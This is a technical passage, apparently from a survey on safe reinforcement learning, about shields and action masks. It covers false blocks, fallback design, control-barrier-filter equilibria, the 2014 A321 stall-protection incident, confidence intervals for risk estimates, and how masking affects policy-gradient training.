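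The strictest mask also blocks some actions the agent needs. Suppose the true load is about to reach 1.30 and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.20. The forecast will fall below 1.20 about 31% of the time, and the mask will then forbid the switch-off the agent needs. This mask still did best of those tested, because learning without some useful actions is better than not learning at all. The test included no threshold above 1.20, so the results don't show at what point extra strictness begins to hurt performance.

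In the third problem, cars arrive at a paint shop in random order, and the agent uses a buffer of parallel lanes to sort them so that the shop changes colour less often. Two of the masks force moves that are provably optimal. One makes the agent take out a car that matches the current colour, and the other makes it send a matching new car straight through an empty lane. Since these masks always leave a best action available, the gap is zero. Another mask makes the agent store each car behind one of the same colour, but this rule is only a plausible heuristic.

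All the masks together roughly halved the number of colour changes with a buffer of eight lanes of eight places, but made almost no difference with two lanes of two places. Part of the improvement comes from an ordinary legality mask, because the agent without masks also had to learn which moves were legal, and took 500,000 steps to reach a positive reward.

Masks based on rules of thumb help most where learning is hard and do the most harm where the agent could have found something better than the rule. Stappert and colleagues suggest that future masks should change as the agent learns, which would suit both cases.

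### Strict requirements

A mask can also lower an agent's reward without containing any error. In the windy drone demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, the zero-risk shield forced the longest route and reduced the agent's reward. The shields that tolerated some risk kept the drone only slightly farther from the walls than the narrow path it chose with no shield. The strict shield correctly classified the gap between the buildings as risky, since the gusts were real. The route was long because the designer had decided to accept no risk.

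Pessimistic assumptions don't always hurt performance. In another of their demonstrations, the shield assumed that a second drone was actively trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent earned about as much reward in the end as the unshielded one, and learned in a fraction of the time. The hard part of that task was avoiding the other drone, which the shield took care of.

### When the mask allows nothing

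Rules that make sense separately can block every action when combined. In the paint shop, there may be a matching car in the buffer and another just arriving. One mask then allows only taking a car out and the other allows only storing one, so no action satisfies both. Stappert and colleagues avoid this by ranking the masks, so that the second applies only in states where the first blocks nothing.

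A single formula can have the same fault. Suppose the inventory agent takes over another warehouse's stock and now has 40 units, with a target of 18. The topping-up rule gives an order of 18 − 40 = −22. The interval mask allows only orders within ten of that, from −32 to −12, and the agent cannot order a negative number. The right action is to order nothing, but the mask blocks it. A simulation that starts with 28 units or fewer would never show this fault, because the mask keeps the total from rising above 28.

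When a mask blocks every action, the result depends on the value the code assigns to blocked logits. If the value is minus infinity, softmax divides zero by zero, and the program usually stops with an error. If it is a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, all the actions have the same score, so the program picks one at random without a warning, as if the mask allowed them all.

Könighofer and colleagues note that it is formally impossible to compute a shield when no safe action exists, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement if possible. They recommend defining a fallback in advance for a system that leaves the winning region while running. The fallback could be a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or a rule that allows only the safest action available.

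The fallback needs as much checking as the mask. Braking is a reasonable fallback for a car on an empty road but may cause a collision on a busy one, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air.

### Safe and stuck

If the designer includes the fallback in the model, the backward pass can check it along with everything else, but the mask may then allow actions that leave the system stuck in the fallback. In the grid from the first section, the drone could only fly north or east, and cells 3A, 4A and 4B were dangerous. If the drone can also hover, and can hold its position in any wind, the backward pass finds no dangerous cells, because the drone can always hover. The mask therefore allows it to fly east from 3A to 4A. In 4A, moving north or east may still end in the building, so the only allowed action is to hover. A drone that enters 4A therefore stays there without crashing but never delivers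 its package.

The shield met its requirement, which was only that the drone must not hit the building. Könighofer and colleagues distinguish such safety requirements from liveness requirements, under which something good must eventually happen. A shield can help with liveness by keeping the agent out of states from which it cannot reach the goal. In the grid, this means forbidding 4A and 4B, which the drone cannot safely leave, and 3A, because either move out of it may end in 4A or 4B. In the remaining cells, the mask allows the moves in the original table, plus hovering. The drone could still hover forever in one of these cells, so the designer also has to assume that the agent will eventually try the other actions.

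Control engineers have studied the same problem in filters based on control barrier functions, which replace the controller's command with the nearest one that doesn't approach the edge of the safe region too fast. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that this kind of method can create stable resting points away from the goal. A system that comes near one settles there. Their controller combined reaching the goal and avoiding the obstacle in a single optimisation, and in one simulation a robot that started far from the obstacle still failed to reach the goal.

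A plain filter can do the same with the numbers from their example. A robot at position (x, y) should reach (0, 0), and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). The controller commands the velocity (−6x, −y), so it corrects a sideways error six times as strongly as a lengthwise one.

At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), the command is (0, −4.5), straight into the obstacle. The filter removes the part of the velocity that leads inward, which here is all of it, so the robot stops. If something nudges the robot along the edge to either side, the strong sideways correction brings it back to the top from anywhere within about 66 degrees. With the gentler command (−x, −y), the top would still be a resting point, but the slightest sideways nudge would send the robot sliding around the obstacle towards the goal.

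*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with the plain filter, every unwanted resting point lies on the edge of the safe region, where the command points into the obstacle and the filter's correction cancels the motion completely. Making the filter brake earlier or later doesn't move these points. For a system whose state has two dimensions, such as a robot's position on a floor, a bounded obstacle creates an odd number of them under mild conditions, and therefore at least one. The example above has three, a stable one at the top and an unstable one at 66 degrees on either side. The paper also describes filtered systems that circle forever or move away without limit, and an obstacle shape that creates a stable resting point whichever stabilising controller the designer uses.

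Even a linear system with a flat safety boundary can reach its goal, get stuck or run away, and *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres and Mousavi, 2026) gives conditions for each outcome. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) points out that a stable resting point can lie arbitrarily close to the unsafe states, so a stuck system may also be close to failing. Designers then choose very conservative safety margins, which block still more useful actions.

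The problem can often be fixed. Reis and colleagues changed their controller so that the direction of its strongest correction rotates near an obstacle, and in their simulations the robot then reached the goal from every starting point shown. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) tuned the controller and the filter together, using simulated runs to score each setting. This could remove the stable resting points while keeping the system safe. At best, one unstable point remains around an obstacle, because paths that pass on the left and right must divide somewhere. An unstable point matters much less in practice, since small disturbances push the system away from it.

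These remedies assume that the designer can change the controller. Someone adding a filter to a finished controller has fewer options, and should test the two together from many starting points to check that the system reaches its goal and never crashes.

### A filter that overruled correct commands

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board took off from Bilbao, Spain. Its flight computers included a protection against stalling, the loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. If the measured angle passes a threshold, the computers lower the nose, and the pilot can no longer use the stick to command an angle above a second, higher limit. This is a hard filter in the sense used here, although it involves no machine learning.

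According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, two of the aircraft's three angle sensors froze in position at about 4.5 degrees during the climb. At first this had no effect. But the threshold for activating the protection falls as the aircraft flies faster, and it had dropped to 4.2 degrees by the time the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. The protection immediately activated and lowered the nose.

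The co-pilot pulled the stick back, up to three quarters of the way, but the nose kept dropping and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back, which stopped the descent about 4,000 feet below where it had begun. The captain then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

The computers compared the three sensors and rejected any whose reading was too far from the average, which works well when one sensor fails. Here two had failed at nearly the same value, so the computers rejected the only working sensor.

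The crew searched the aircraft's handbook and found no procedure for the situation. Technicians on the ground first suggested switching off the data unit connected to the third sensor, which changed nothing. They then worked out from the sensor values that the other two sensors might be frozen. About 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off the data unit for one of those two sensors. That put the flight controls into a mode without the stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally again. It landed safely, with no injuries.

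The rule was sound, but the computers applied it to a false reading. This led the filter to block a safe action, whereas the wrong readings in the previous section can lead a filter to allow a dangerous one. The false block was itself dangerous because the filter also replaced the pilots' command with its own. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2015), from the European aviation regulator, warned that in the worst case even pulling the stick fully back could not stop the nose from dropping. Diving increases the speed, which lowers the threshold further, so the computers keep pushing the nose down.

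The regulators kept the protection but required a procedure for turning it off and more reliable inputs. In December 2014, EASA mandated an emergency procedure in which the crew switches off two of the three data units. The 2015 directive required airlines to replace captain's and first officer's sensors of the types most affected by bad weather. A 2016 rule from the US Department of Transportation required new software that was better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. Further reports of multiple blockages led to another upgrade, which FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) made mandatory for an estimated 1,250 US-registered aircraft.

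### When a filter costs nothing

Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that a perfect filter, with no false permits and no false blocks, can keep an agent safe without reducing its performance, even though the examples so far suggest otherwise. An agent that learns with such a filter, and keeps using it afterwards, can get as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

The proof compares two problems. In the first, the agent may choose only safe actions. In the second, it may propose any action, and the filter replaces unsafe proposals with safe actions. A perfect filter passes every safe action and outputs only safe actions, so the actions that can be executed in each state are the same in both problems. The best return from each state therefore satisfies the same equation in both. With discounting and bounded rewards, that equation has only one solution, so the best returns are equal.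 If a policy's return in the filtered problem is within some small amount of the best, it is also within that amount of the best return in the first problem.

The drone's long detour is consistent with this theorem, which compares the agent only with policies that take no risk. Among those, the long route may well have been the best. The theorem doesn't cover the mask against idling, which blocks a safe action.

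Oh and colleagues assume that the agent starts in the winning region, that the environment's behaviour doesn't change over time, and that a perfect filter exists. The last assumption doesn't hold for real filters, because a perfect filter requires the exact winning region, and the standard method for computing it doesn't work beyond about six continuous dimensions. The two driving tasks in their experiments had 40 and 72 observed quantities, so Oh and colleagues used two approximate filters.

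The first filter used a neural network to estimate how safe each state was. It let some unsafe actions through, but training with it led to fewer violations than training without a filter. The second filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could come almost to a stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each task. However, it blocks a safe action whenever its fallback cannot bring the car almost to a stop in time, even if a better fallback could.

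Agents trained with either filter earned at least as much return as agents trained by two standard methods without a filter. On one task, the agent with the simulating filter earned clearly more than the unfiltered agents. A filter only removes options, so it cannot have raised the highest possible return, and the unfiltered agents must have fallen short of it. The experiments show that a good approximate filter can make learning safer and sometimes faster, but a comparison with these agents doesn't measure how much return was lost to the filter's false blocks.

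The earlier bound can supply the missing result for a filter that is too strict but never allows an unsafe action and always leaves at least one action. The derivation is the same, except that the gap in each state is now the difference in value between the best safe action and the best action the filter allows. If the filter is perfect, the gap is zero in every state, which agrees with the theorem.

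## Estimating the model from data and setting the margin

A shield that limits the risk of a crash to 1% requires the probability of each dangerous outcome. Most of the shields described so far were given these probabilities as part of the model. In practice, someone usually has to estimate them from a simulator, old logs or the agent's own experience, and the estimates will be at least slightly wrong. An interval model accounts for this error by giving each probability as a range, and the shield uses the worst value in the range.

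### No slips in 100 trials

Suppose a robot must cross a wet ledge, where a slip means a fall. The shield should allow the crossing only if the probability of a slip is at most 1%. The designer tests the crossing 100 times over a safety net, and the robot never slips.

The simplest estimate of the slip probability is the observed frequency, which is 0. A shield that uses this point estimate treats a slip as impossible and allows the crossing. But a robot that slips 2% of the time has a 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% chance of completing 100 trials without a slip, so allowing the crossing could easily be a false permit.

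To find a range instead, the designer can calculate a 95% upper bound on the slip probability, which is the value p at which 100 clean trials would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3%. The interval shield uses this worst-case value and blocks the crossing because it exceeds the 1% limit. After n clean trials the bound is about 3/n, and it falls to 1% at 299 trials. If one slip occurs, 473 trials are needed to reach the same bound.

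Drug regulators use the same formula. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a drug may cause a side effect even if no patient in a trial has it, so 3/n serves as the upper limit on the risk. The rule can overstate the frequency of side effects that nobody has observed, and in a shield the same caution produces false blocks.

The margin also depends on the statistical method. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the reasoning above to any number of slips, but it usually splits the 5% between an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound after 100 clean trials is then 3.6%, and lowering it to 1% takes 368 clean trials. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and, for a given number of trials, gives every estimate the same margin, whether it is near 0 or near one half. With 100 trials that margin is 13.6 percentage points, and shrinking it to 1 point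 takes 18,445 trials. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compared such methods and found that Clopper–Pearson gives narrower intervals for probabilities near 0 and 1, such as those of rare accidents.

A realistic model has many uncertain probabilities. Suppose the ledge has 20 sections and the robot crosses each one 100 times without a slip. For all 20 intervals to be right with 95% confidence, each gets only a twentieth of the 5% allowance for error, which raises the upper bound on each section's slip probability to 5.8%. The shield uses the upper bound for every section, so its estimate of the risk for the whole ledge comes to 70%. If the designer knows that all the sections are equally slippery, the 2,000 trials can be pooled, and the upper bound for the whole ledge falls to 3%. Reaching that bound without this knowledge would take many more trials. But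 if one section is icier than the rest, pooling the trials hides the difference.

### A shield for the worst case

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn such intervals into a shield in three steps.

1. They sample every action in every state of a simulator and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition. Their safety model for Pac-Man leaves out the coins, which could be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways, and keeps 4,624 states.
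2. For each state, they compute the lowest risk the agent can achieve if an adversary picks the transition probabilities from the intervals. Unsafe states have risk 1. Elsewhere, the adversary shifts as much probability as the intervals allow towards the riskiest next states, and the agent takes the action with the lowest resulting risk. The calculation repeats until the values settle.
3. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the limit. At each step it proposes an action, or a random mix of actions, and a budget for every state that might follow. Each of these budgets must be at least the risk computed for that state in step 2. The shield allows the proposal if the expected next budget, under the worst probabilities, is no larger than the current one.

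In the earlier four-move example, action B causes a crash with probability 0.1, which is also the limit. A crash needs a budget of 1, so choosing B uses 0.1 × 1 and leaves nothing for the case where the agent survives. From then on, the shield allows only the safe action. Now suppose the data narrow B's crash probability only to between 0.08 and 0.12. The shield uses the upper value, 0.12, so the agent can no longer choose B with certainty, but it can still choose B with probability 5/6, because 5/6 × 0.12 = 0.1.

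The budget also avoids the coin-toss problem of Heck and colleagues, where a shield had no information about what the agent would have done after the other outcome. Here the agent has to divide its budget between the outcomes before the toss, so it must learn how to divide the budget as well as how to act. With a limit of 50%, it can assign a budget of 1 to heads and 0 to tails, and the shield then allows the fatal action only after heads. In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a simpler rule that raises the budget of every next state by the same amount, which leaves the agent less freedom in dividing it.

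They prove that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy it admits stays within the risk limit for all probabilities in the intervals. They also prove that it is optimal: for any policy that stays within the limit for all these probabilities, the shield admits one that earns at least as much reward. If step 2 only approximates the values, the reward may fall short by a bounded amount.

Both results concern the interval model. A policy that is safe in the real environment can still be blocked because it would be unsafe at the far end of some interval, as with the robot after 100 clean trials. Another theorem bounds the reward this loses, and the bound shrinks as the intervals narrow.

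The safety guarantee holds in the real environment if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, which happens with the chosen confidence. It also requires a finite safety model and a starting state from which the agent can meet the limit even in the worst case. If the data came from a simulator, the confidence applies to the simulator's probabilities and doesn't account for any difference between the simulator and the real machine.

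The optimality theorem further assumes that the history of the simplified states determines the full history. This is true of Pac-Man, since Pac-Man's path shows which coins remain. It isn't true of one of the test tasks, a video-streaming buffer, because the safety model leaves out a buffer level that changes at random. The shield is still safe there, but the theorem doesn't apply.

The experiments covered six tasks, with risk limits from 1% to 50% and between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The interval shields met the limits. A shield built on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit when it had a small or moderate number of samples. With too little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no interval shield could meet the limit. As the data grew, the rewards approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities.

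Each safety evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. By the same calculation as for the ledge, even 15 episodes without a failure show only that the risk is below 18%. The case for safety therefore depends on the proof, and the experiments are more useful for judging how much data the method needs.

### Working from old records

A simulator that can be set to any state is not always available. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) instead compute Hoeffding intervals from a fixed set of records left by an earlier policy. For each action, they then compute the worst-case probability that the agent enters an unsafe state before reaching a target or never reaches the target. The shield allows an action if this probability is below a threshold θ.

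Their theorem guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that every allowed action has a failure probability of at most θ in the real environment if the agent takes the safest actions afterwards. Unlike the budget shield, this shield does not account for past risk, so θ does not limit the risk of a whole run. The theorem also assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible and that every state has at least one action below the threshold. If a state has none, the program allows the actions closest to the threshold, and the theorem no longer applies.

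Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times on four tasks, using two existing methods for improving a policy from records, with and without the shield. The shield generally helped most when records were scarce. In a Pac-Man task with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of the shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run, whatever the amount of data. On a frozen lake with holes, the shielded policies that were learned from few records avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The comparison did not include a shield based on point estimates, so it is unclear how much of the shield's benefit came from the intervals.

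In some tasks, the earlier policy performed worse under a shield built from more records. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen θ to work well with small datasets, where the wide intervals blocked even actions whose true risk was well below θ. This gave an extra safety margin, which disappeared as more records narrowed the intervals and the same θ let in riskier actions. A designer can avoid this by setting θ to the true risk that would be acceptable with unlimited data.

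### Updating the shield during training

If there are no records, the agent has to collect data while the shield is in use. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) recompute the model and the shield at regular intervals during training. The designer again supplies the list of possible transitions. In 5% of steps, the agent ignores the shield and picks an action at random, since blocked actions would otherwise produce no data. They tested 21 configurations, with 100 runs of each, on five tasks.

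The estimators come from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022). One gives Hoeffding intervals. The default starts with a wide interval and gradually moves its ends towards the observed frequencies, but it has no statistical guarantee. The third gives a point estimate, calculated as if the agent had already seen every possible outcome several times. With the settings used, 100 crossings of the ledge without a slip would give a slip probability of 9/118 ≈ 7.6%, which is more cautious than the 3% bound.

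A point estimate can therefore overestimate rare dangers as well as underestimate them. In a task where an ant must walk around a predator, the shield with this estimator almost never let the agent leave its starting area.

In most tasks, the default shield led to about as many safety violations during training as an oracle shield computed from the true probabilities. It could cost much more reward, however. In a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policies compared as follows:

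| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Oracle | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive, default settings | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The reward dropped at the first update in three of the five tasks. Before that update, every action looked too risky, so the shield mostly used its fallback, which allows the actions closest to the safest one. The update changed the shield so much that the agent had to adapt as if to a new environment. The reward then recovered.

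The next table shows how the time between updates affected the final policies. Each cell gives the reward and the probability of an unsafe episode. In the aircraft task the agent must avoid another plane, and in the sinkhole task it must reach goals scattered among holes.

| Task | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 (default) | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.99, 10.5% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.72, 7.0% |
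| Ant | −10.74, 9.7% | −10.46, 11.0% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 84.78, 4.1% | 57.05, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 8.27, 3.9% | 12.92, 8.2% |

No single interval between updates was best everywhere. Several policies exceeded the shield's 5% threshold. This threshold again applies to single actions, not to the whole run, and the fallback can relax it.

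Brorholt and colleagues also measured how far the estimated model was from the true one. For each action, they added up the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities, halved the sum, and averaged the results over the whole model. Most of the improvement came at the first update, and the average changed little after that because the agent seldom visited many of the states. An agent doesn't need accurate probabilities for states it never visits, so this average is a poor measure of the shield's accuracy in the states that matter.

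A shield can also be optimistic and assume the best value in each interval, which encourages exploration. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the pessimistic shield blocks it and the optimistic one allows it. The pessimistic shield did not always produce the safer final policy. In the aircraft task, it kept the agent on the most familiar route, although a less familiar one might have been safer.

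### Checking the data more than once

The figure of 299 clean trials is valid only if the designer chose the number of trials beforehand. Suppose the robot's true slip probability is just above 1%, and the designer checks the bound three times, passing the robot if it has no slips in 299 trials, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. Each check alone would wrongly pass the robot about 5% of the time, but the chance that it passes at least one is about 9%.

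Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for standard intervals and some true probabilities, someone who keeps checking forever is certain to eventually find an interval that excludes the true value. They found that the correctness proofs of several published methods that alternate between sampling and checking don't account for this. The Hoeffding version of the adaptive shield has a similar weakness, because it divides its allowance for error among the transitions but not among the updates.

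The simplest remedy is to plan the checks and divide the allowance among them. With three equal shares, the first check needs 408 clean trials instead of 299. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the chosen confidence, however often the data are checked. Kueffner and colleagues built several into a tool for analysing models with unknown probabilities, and it needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method, so the stronger guarantee does not necessarily require more data.

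### Choosing the confidence, the limit and the amount of data

The ledge example shows how the two kinds of error trade off. Take a 1% limit and two crossings, one with a true slip probability of 2%, which the shield should block, and one with 0.2%, which it should allow. The table gives the chance that each shield gets them wrong, using the 95% upper bound for the interval shield:

| Trials | Point estimate: false permit at 2% | Point estimate: false block at 0.2% | Interval: false permit at 2% | Interval: false block at 0.2% |
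|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| 300 | 15% | under 1% | 0.2% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 1% | under 1% | under 0.1% | 5% |

Both shields do well on these two crossings with 1,000 trials, so the choice between them matters most when data are scarce. It also matters for actions close to the limit. If the true probability is barely above 1%, the point-estimate shield allows the crossing more than half the time in all three rows, while the interval shield allows it at most 5% of the time.

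The minimum of 299 trials is enough for the shield to allow a crossing only if the robot never slips during them. A crossing with a slip probability of 0.2% is safe enough to allow, but the robot has a 45% chance of slipping at least once in 299 trials, which would make the shield block it. A designer should therefore plan for more trials.

The confidence level deserves as much thought as the risk limit, because the shield guarantees nothing if the true probabilities lie outside the intervals. With 95% confidence and a 1% limit, the overall probability of a crash is guaranteed only to be at most 5% + 1% = 6%, and most of that comes from the chance that the model is wrong. A wrong model also affects every robot that uses it. Raising the confidence takes fairly few extra trials. Going from 95% to 99.9% increases the number of clean trials needed from 299 to 688. Lowering the limit from 1% to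 0.1% at 95% confidence increases it to 2,995 and still leaves a 5% chance that the limit doesn't hold, so it makes little sense to tighten the limit that far without also raising the confidence.

### What the intervals leave out

These intervals cover only the transitions that the model lists. If the ledge can also crumble, but nobody thought of that or saw it happen in the trials, the model has no interval for it and the shield treats it as impossible.

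Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can learn the list of transitions from data, but only by assuming that no transition is rarer than some minimum probability. Once the lower bounds for the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 minus this minimum, too little probability is left for another outcome. Meggendorfer and colleagues give the threshold as the minimum itself, which would end the search far too early. For the ledge, with a minimum of 1%, the search ends after 368 trials without a slip, and the model then doesn't include the slip. If the true slip probability is 0.5%, the interval shield is then wrong in the same way as the point estimate. That may be acceptable for one crossing, but a robot that crosses 1,000 times will almost certainly fall.

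Kueffner and colleagues explain why a guarantee with no time limit needs some such assumption. A robot that crosses the ledge forever will never fall if the slip probability is exactly 0, but is certain to fall eventually if the probability is one in a billion. No finite number of trials without a slip can distinguish these two cases.

More data can't make up for a missing feature either. If the model doesn't include whether the ledge is icy, 10,000 summer trials without a failure give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, and the shield will still use that figure in January, when the ledge may be icy.

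## Training a policy under a wrong mask

If a mask wrongly blocks an action during training, the policy never tries that action, so its results can't reveal the error. A policy trained with one mask may also fail when that mask changes slightly.

### Why a false block leaves no trace

Most of the studies below use policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out well. Suppose the agent takes action a and receives return G. The program computes the derivative of log π(a), the log probability of a, with respect to each logit, and shifts that logit in proportion to G times the derivative. Since log π(a) = l(a) − log Σ exp(l(a′)), where l(a) is the logit of a, the derivative is 1 − π(a) for the logit of the action taken and −π(i) for the logit of any other action i.

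Take three actions with equal logits, and let the agent take action 1 and receive a return of 1. The table shows the direction of the update:

| | Action 1 (taken) | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Gradient without a mask | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Probability with action 3 blocked | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Gradient with action 3 blocked | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

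The mask replaces the third logit with a constant, so the third logit no longer affects any probability and its gradient is exactly 0. More generally, the expected gradient for logit i, averaged over the actions the agent might take, is π(i) × A(i), where the advantage A(i) is how much better action i is than the policy's average. For a blocked action, π(i) is 0, so the gradient is 0 even if the action is the best one available.

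The agent never takes the action either. Imagine two environments that differ only in what one blocked action would do. Training under the same mask produces the same data, with the same probabilities, in both. No study of the reward curves or logs can therefore show which environment they came from, or whether the block was a mistake. A false permit is different, because the agent can take the action and the record then shows the result. (A policy can also learn to seek out false permits, as the next section explains.)

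In a neural network, the logit of a blocked action still changes, because all states share most of the network's parameters. If the action is allowed in other states, updates from those states also change its logit in the state where it is blocked. A high or low logit for a blocked action in the logs is therefore an extrapolation from other states.

Finding out whether a blocked action is valid usually requires trying it. Reboul and colleagues study an agent that must discover an unknown mask. They divide actions into those that past attempts prove valid, those they prove invalid, and uncertified ones. In their model, validity depends on a weighted sum of d known features, and each attempt reveals the exact sum, so trying one action can settle the status of others. A sensible agent then makes at most d mistakes, but in the worst case it cannot avoid making mistakes. If an invalid action ends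 an episode of H steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step, the expected loss over T episodes is at least H/4 × min(T, d − 1). With 100 steps, 21 features and at least 20 episodes, this bound is 500, the maximum reward from five full episodes.

How much reward an agent loses by experimenting depends on where it does so. In one example, the agent faces a row of doors, and a single door gives the full reward of H. Most of the others end the episode with nothing, but some lead to a detour that earns almost as much and ends at the same choice of doors. A wrong guess loses H at the start but only 2 at the end of the detour. An agent that plans its experiments takes the detour, but one that assumes every untested door is the good one never does, because it can earn at most H − 1 there. A designer who suspects false blocks can test the blocked actions where a failure loses little reward, provided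 the same rule determines which actions are valid there.

### A correct gradient for the masked problem

Game-playing programs already used masks widely when Huang and Ontañón (2020) justified the practice theoretically in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. In any given state, a mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is too. The policy gradient theorem therefore applies to it, so the update is the true gradient of the masked policy's return.

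The proof holds even if the mask is wrong. Under a mask with false blocks, training still improves the masked policy correctly, but the best policy it can find may be worse than the best unmasked policy, by the gaps derived earlier.

Their experiments used μRTS, a small strategy game in which the agent sends a worker to harvest resources. The mask covered only the choice of which unit to command and which to attack, so other invalid commands remained possible. On the largest map, a random choice of unit is valid 0.35% of the time. The table compares the average return of four approaches:

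| Map | Penalty for invalid actions (best setting) | Mask | Mask used only to choose actions | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

The agents trained with a mask and then run without it still harvested something, but on the largest map they chose an invalid unit about 150 times in an episode of at most 200 steps.

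The fourth column shows what happens when the program chooses actions with the mask but computes the update from the unmasked probabilities, which is an easy mistake to make. The returns look fine, and on the smallest map they were the best of any method. But the policy changed far more between updates than with the other methods, and on the largest map the agent needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

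The three-action example shows where the extra changes come from. Suppose actions 1 and 2 both return 1, so there is nothing to learn. The correct masked update averages to zero, but the update computed with unmasked probabilities averages to (+1/6, +1/6, −1/3), so the logits keep drifting. Subtracting the average return removes this drift, but another problem remains in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Huang and Ontañón used. PPO reuses each batch of data several times. It divides each recorded action's new probability by its old one, and further change stops improving the objective once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2.

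If an update lowers only the blocked action's logit, the unmasked probabilities can go from 1/3 each to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The agent still takes actions 1 and 2 half the time each, but the unmasked ratio for both is 1.35, which is outside the range. The error can also hide a real change. If the unmasked probabilities become 0.33, 0.10 and 0.57, the ratio for action 1 is still about 1, although the agent now takes that action 77% of the time instead of 50%.

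The remedy is to store the mask with every recorded step and apply that same mask during the update, as *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) does for an agent that divides goods fairly. This matters especially when someone corrects the mask during training, because the update should still use the old mask, including its mistakes, for steps recorded under it. If the corrected mask blocks an action that the agent has already taken, the program will assign that action probability 0 and try to take the logarithm of 0.

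The same mismatch occurs in reinforcement learning for language models. Many systems generate text with top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. This is also a mask, though it is set by the model's own probabilities. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two ways to make training consistent with sampling. The training program can apply the recorded mask in its softmax, or the developer can turn off top-p truncation, as in the paper's experiments.

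### Why unmasked training suppresses rare actions

Masks often help even when an invalid action would do no harm, and the proof by Huang and Ontañón doesn't explain why. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. For example, an unmasked agent may have to walk down a long corridor to reach a staircase. The action "descend" is useless in the corridor, so every update there lowers its logit. Because the network shares parameters between states, the logit also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet visited. When the agent gets there, it almost never tries to descend.

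Their theorem bounds the probability of such an action a at a state s* that the agent has not yet reached. After T updates,

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n,

where n is the number of actions and K is the total downward push so far. Each update adds to K the amount

η × φ(s*) · average of [π(a | s) × |A(s, a)| × φ(s)],

where η is the learning rate, φ(s) is the list of features that the network computes for state s, and the average runs over the visited states.

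The proof has three steps. In each visited state, a is worse than some valid action, so its expected logit change, π × A, is negative. The logit is the product of the state's features and the action's weights, so the same weight change also lowers the logit of a at s* if the features of s* resemble those of the visited states. The logit changes of all actions add up to zero, so the denominator of the softmax at s* cannot fall below its starting value. The probability of a at s* therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−K). With 43 actions, a total push of K = 5.5 lowers it from 2.3% to below 0.01%.

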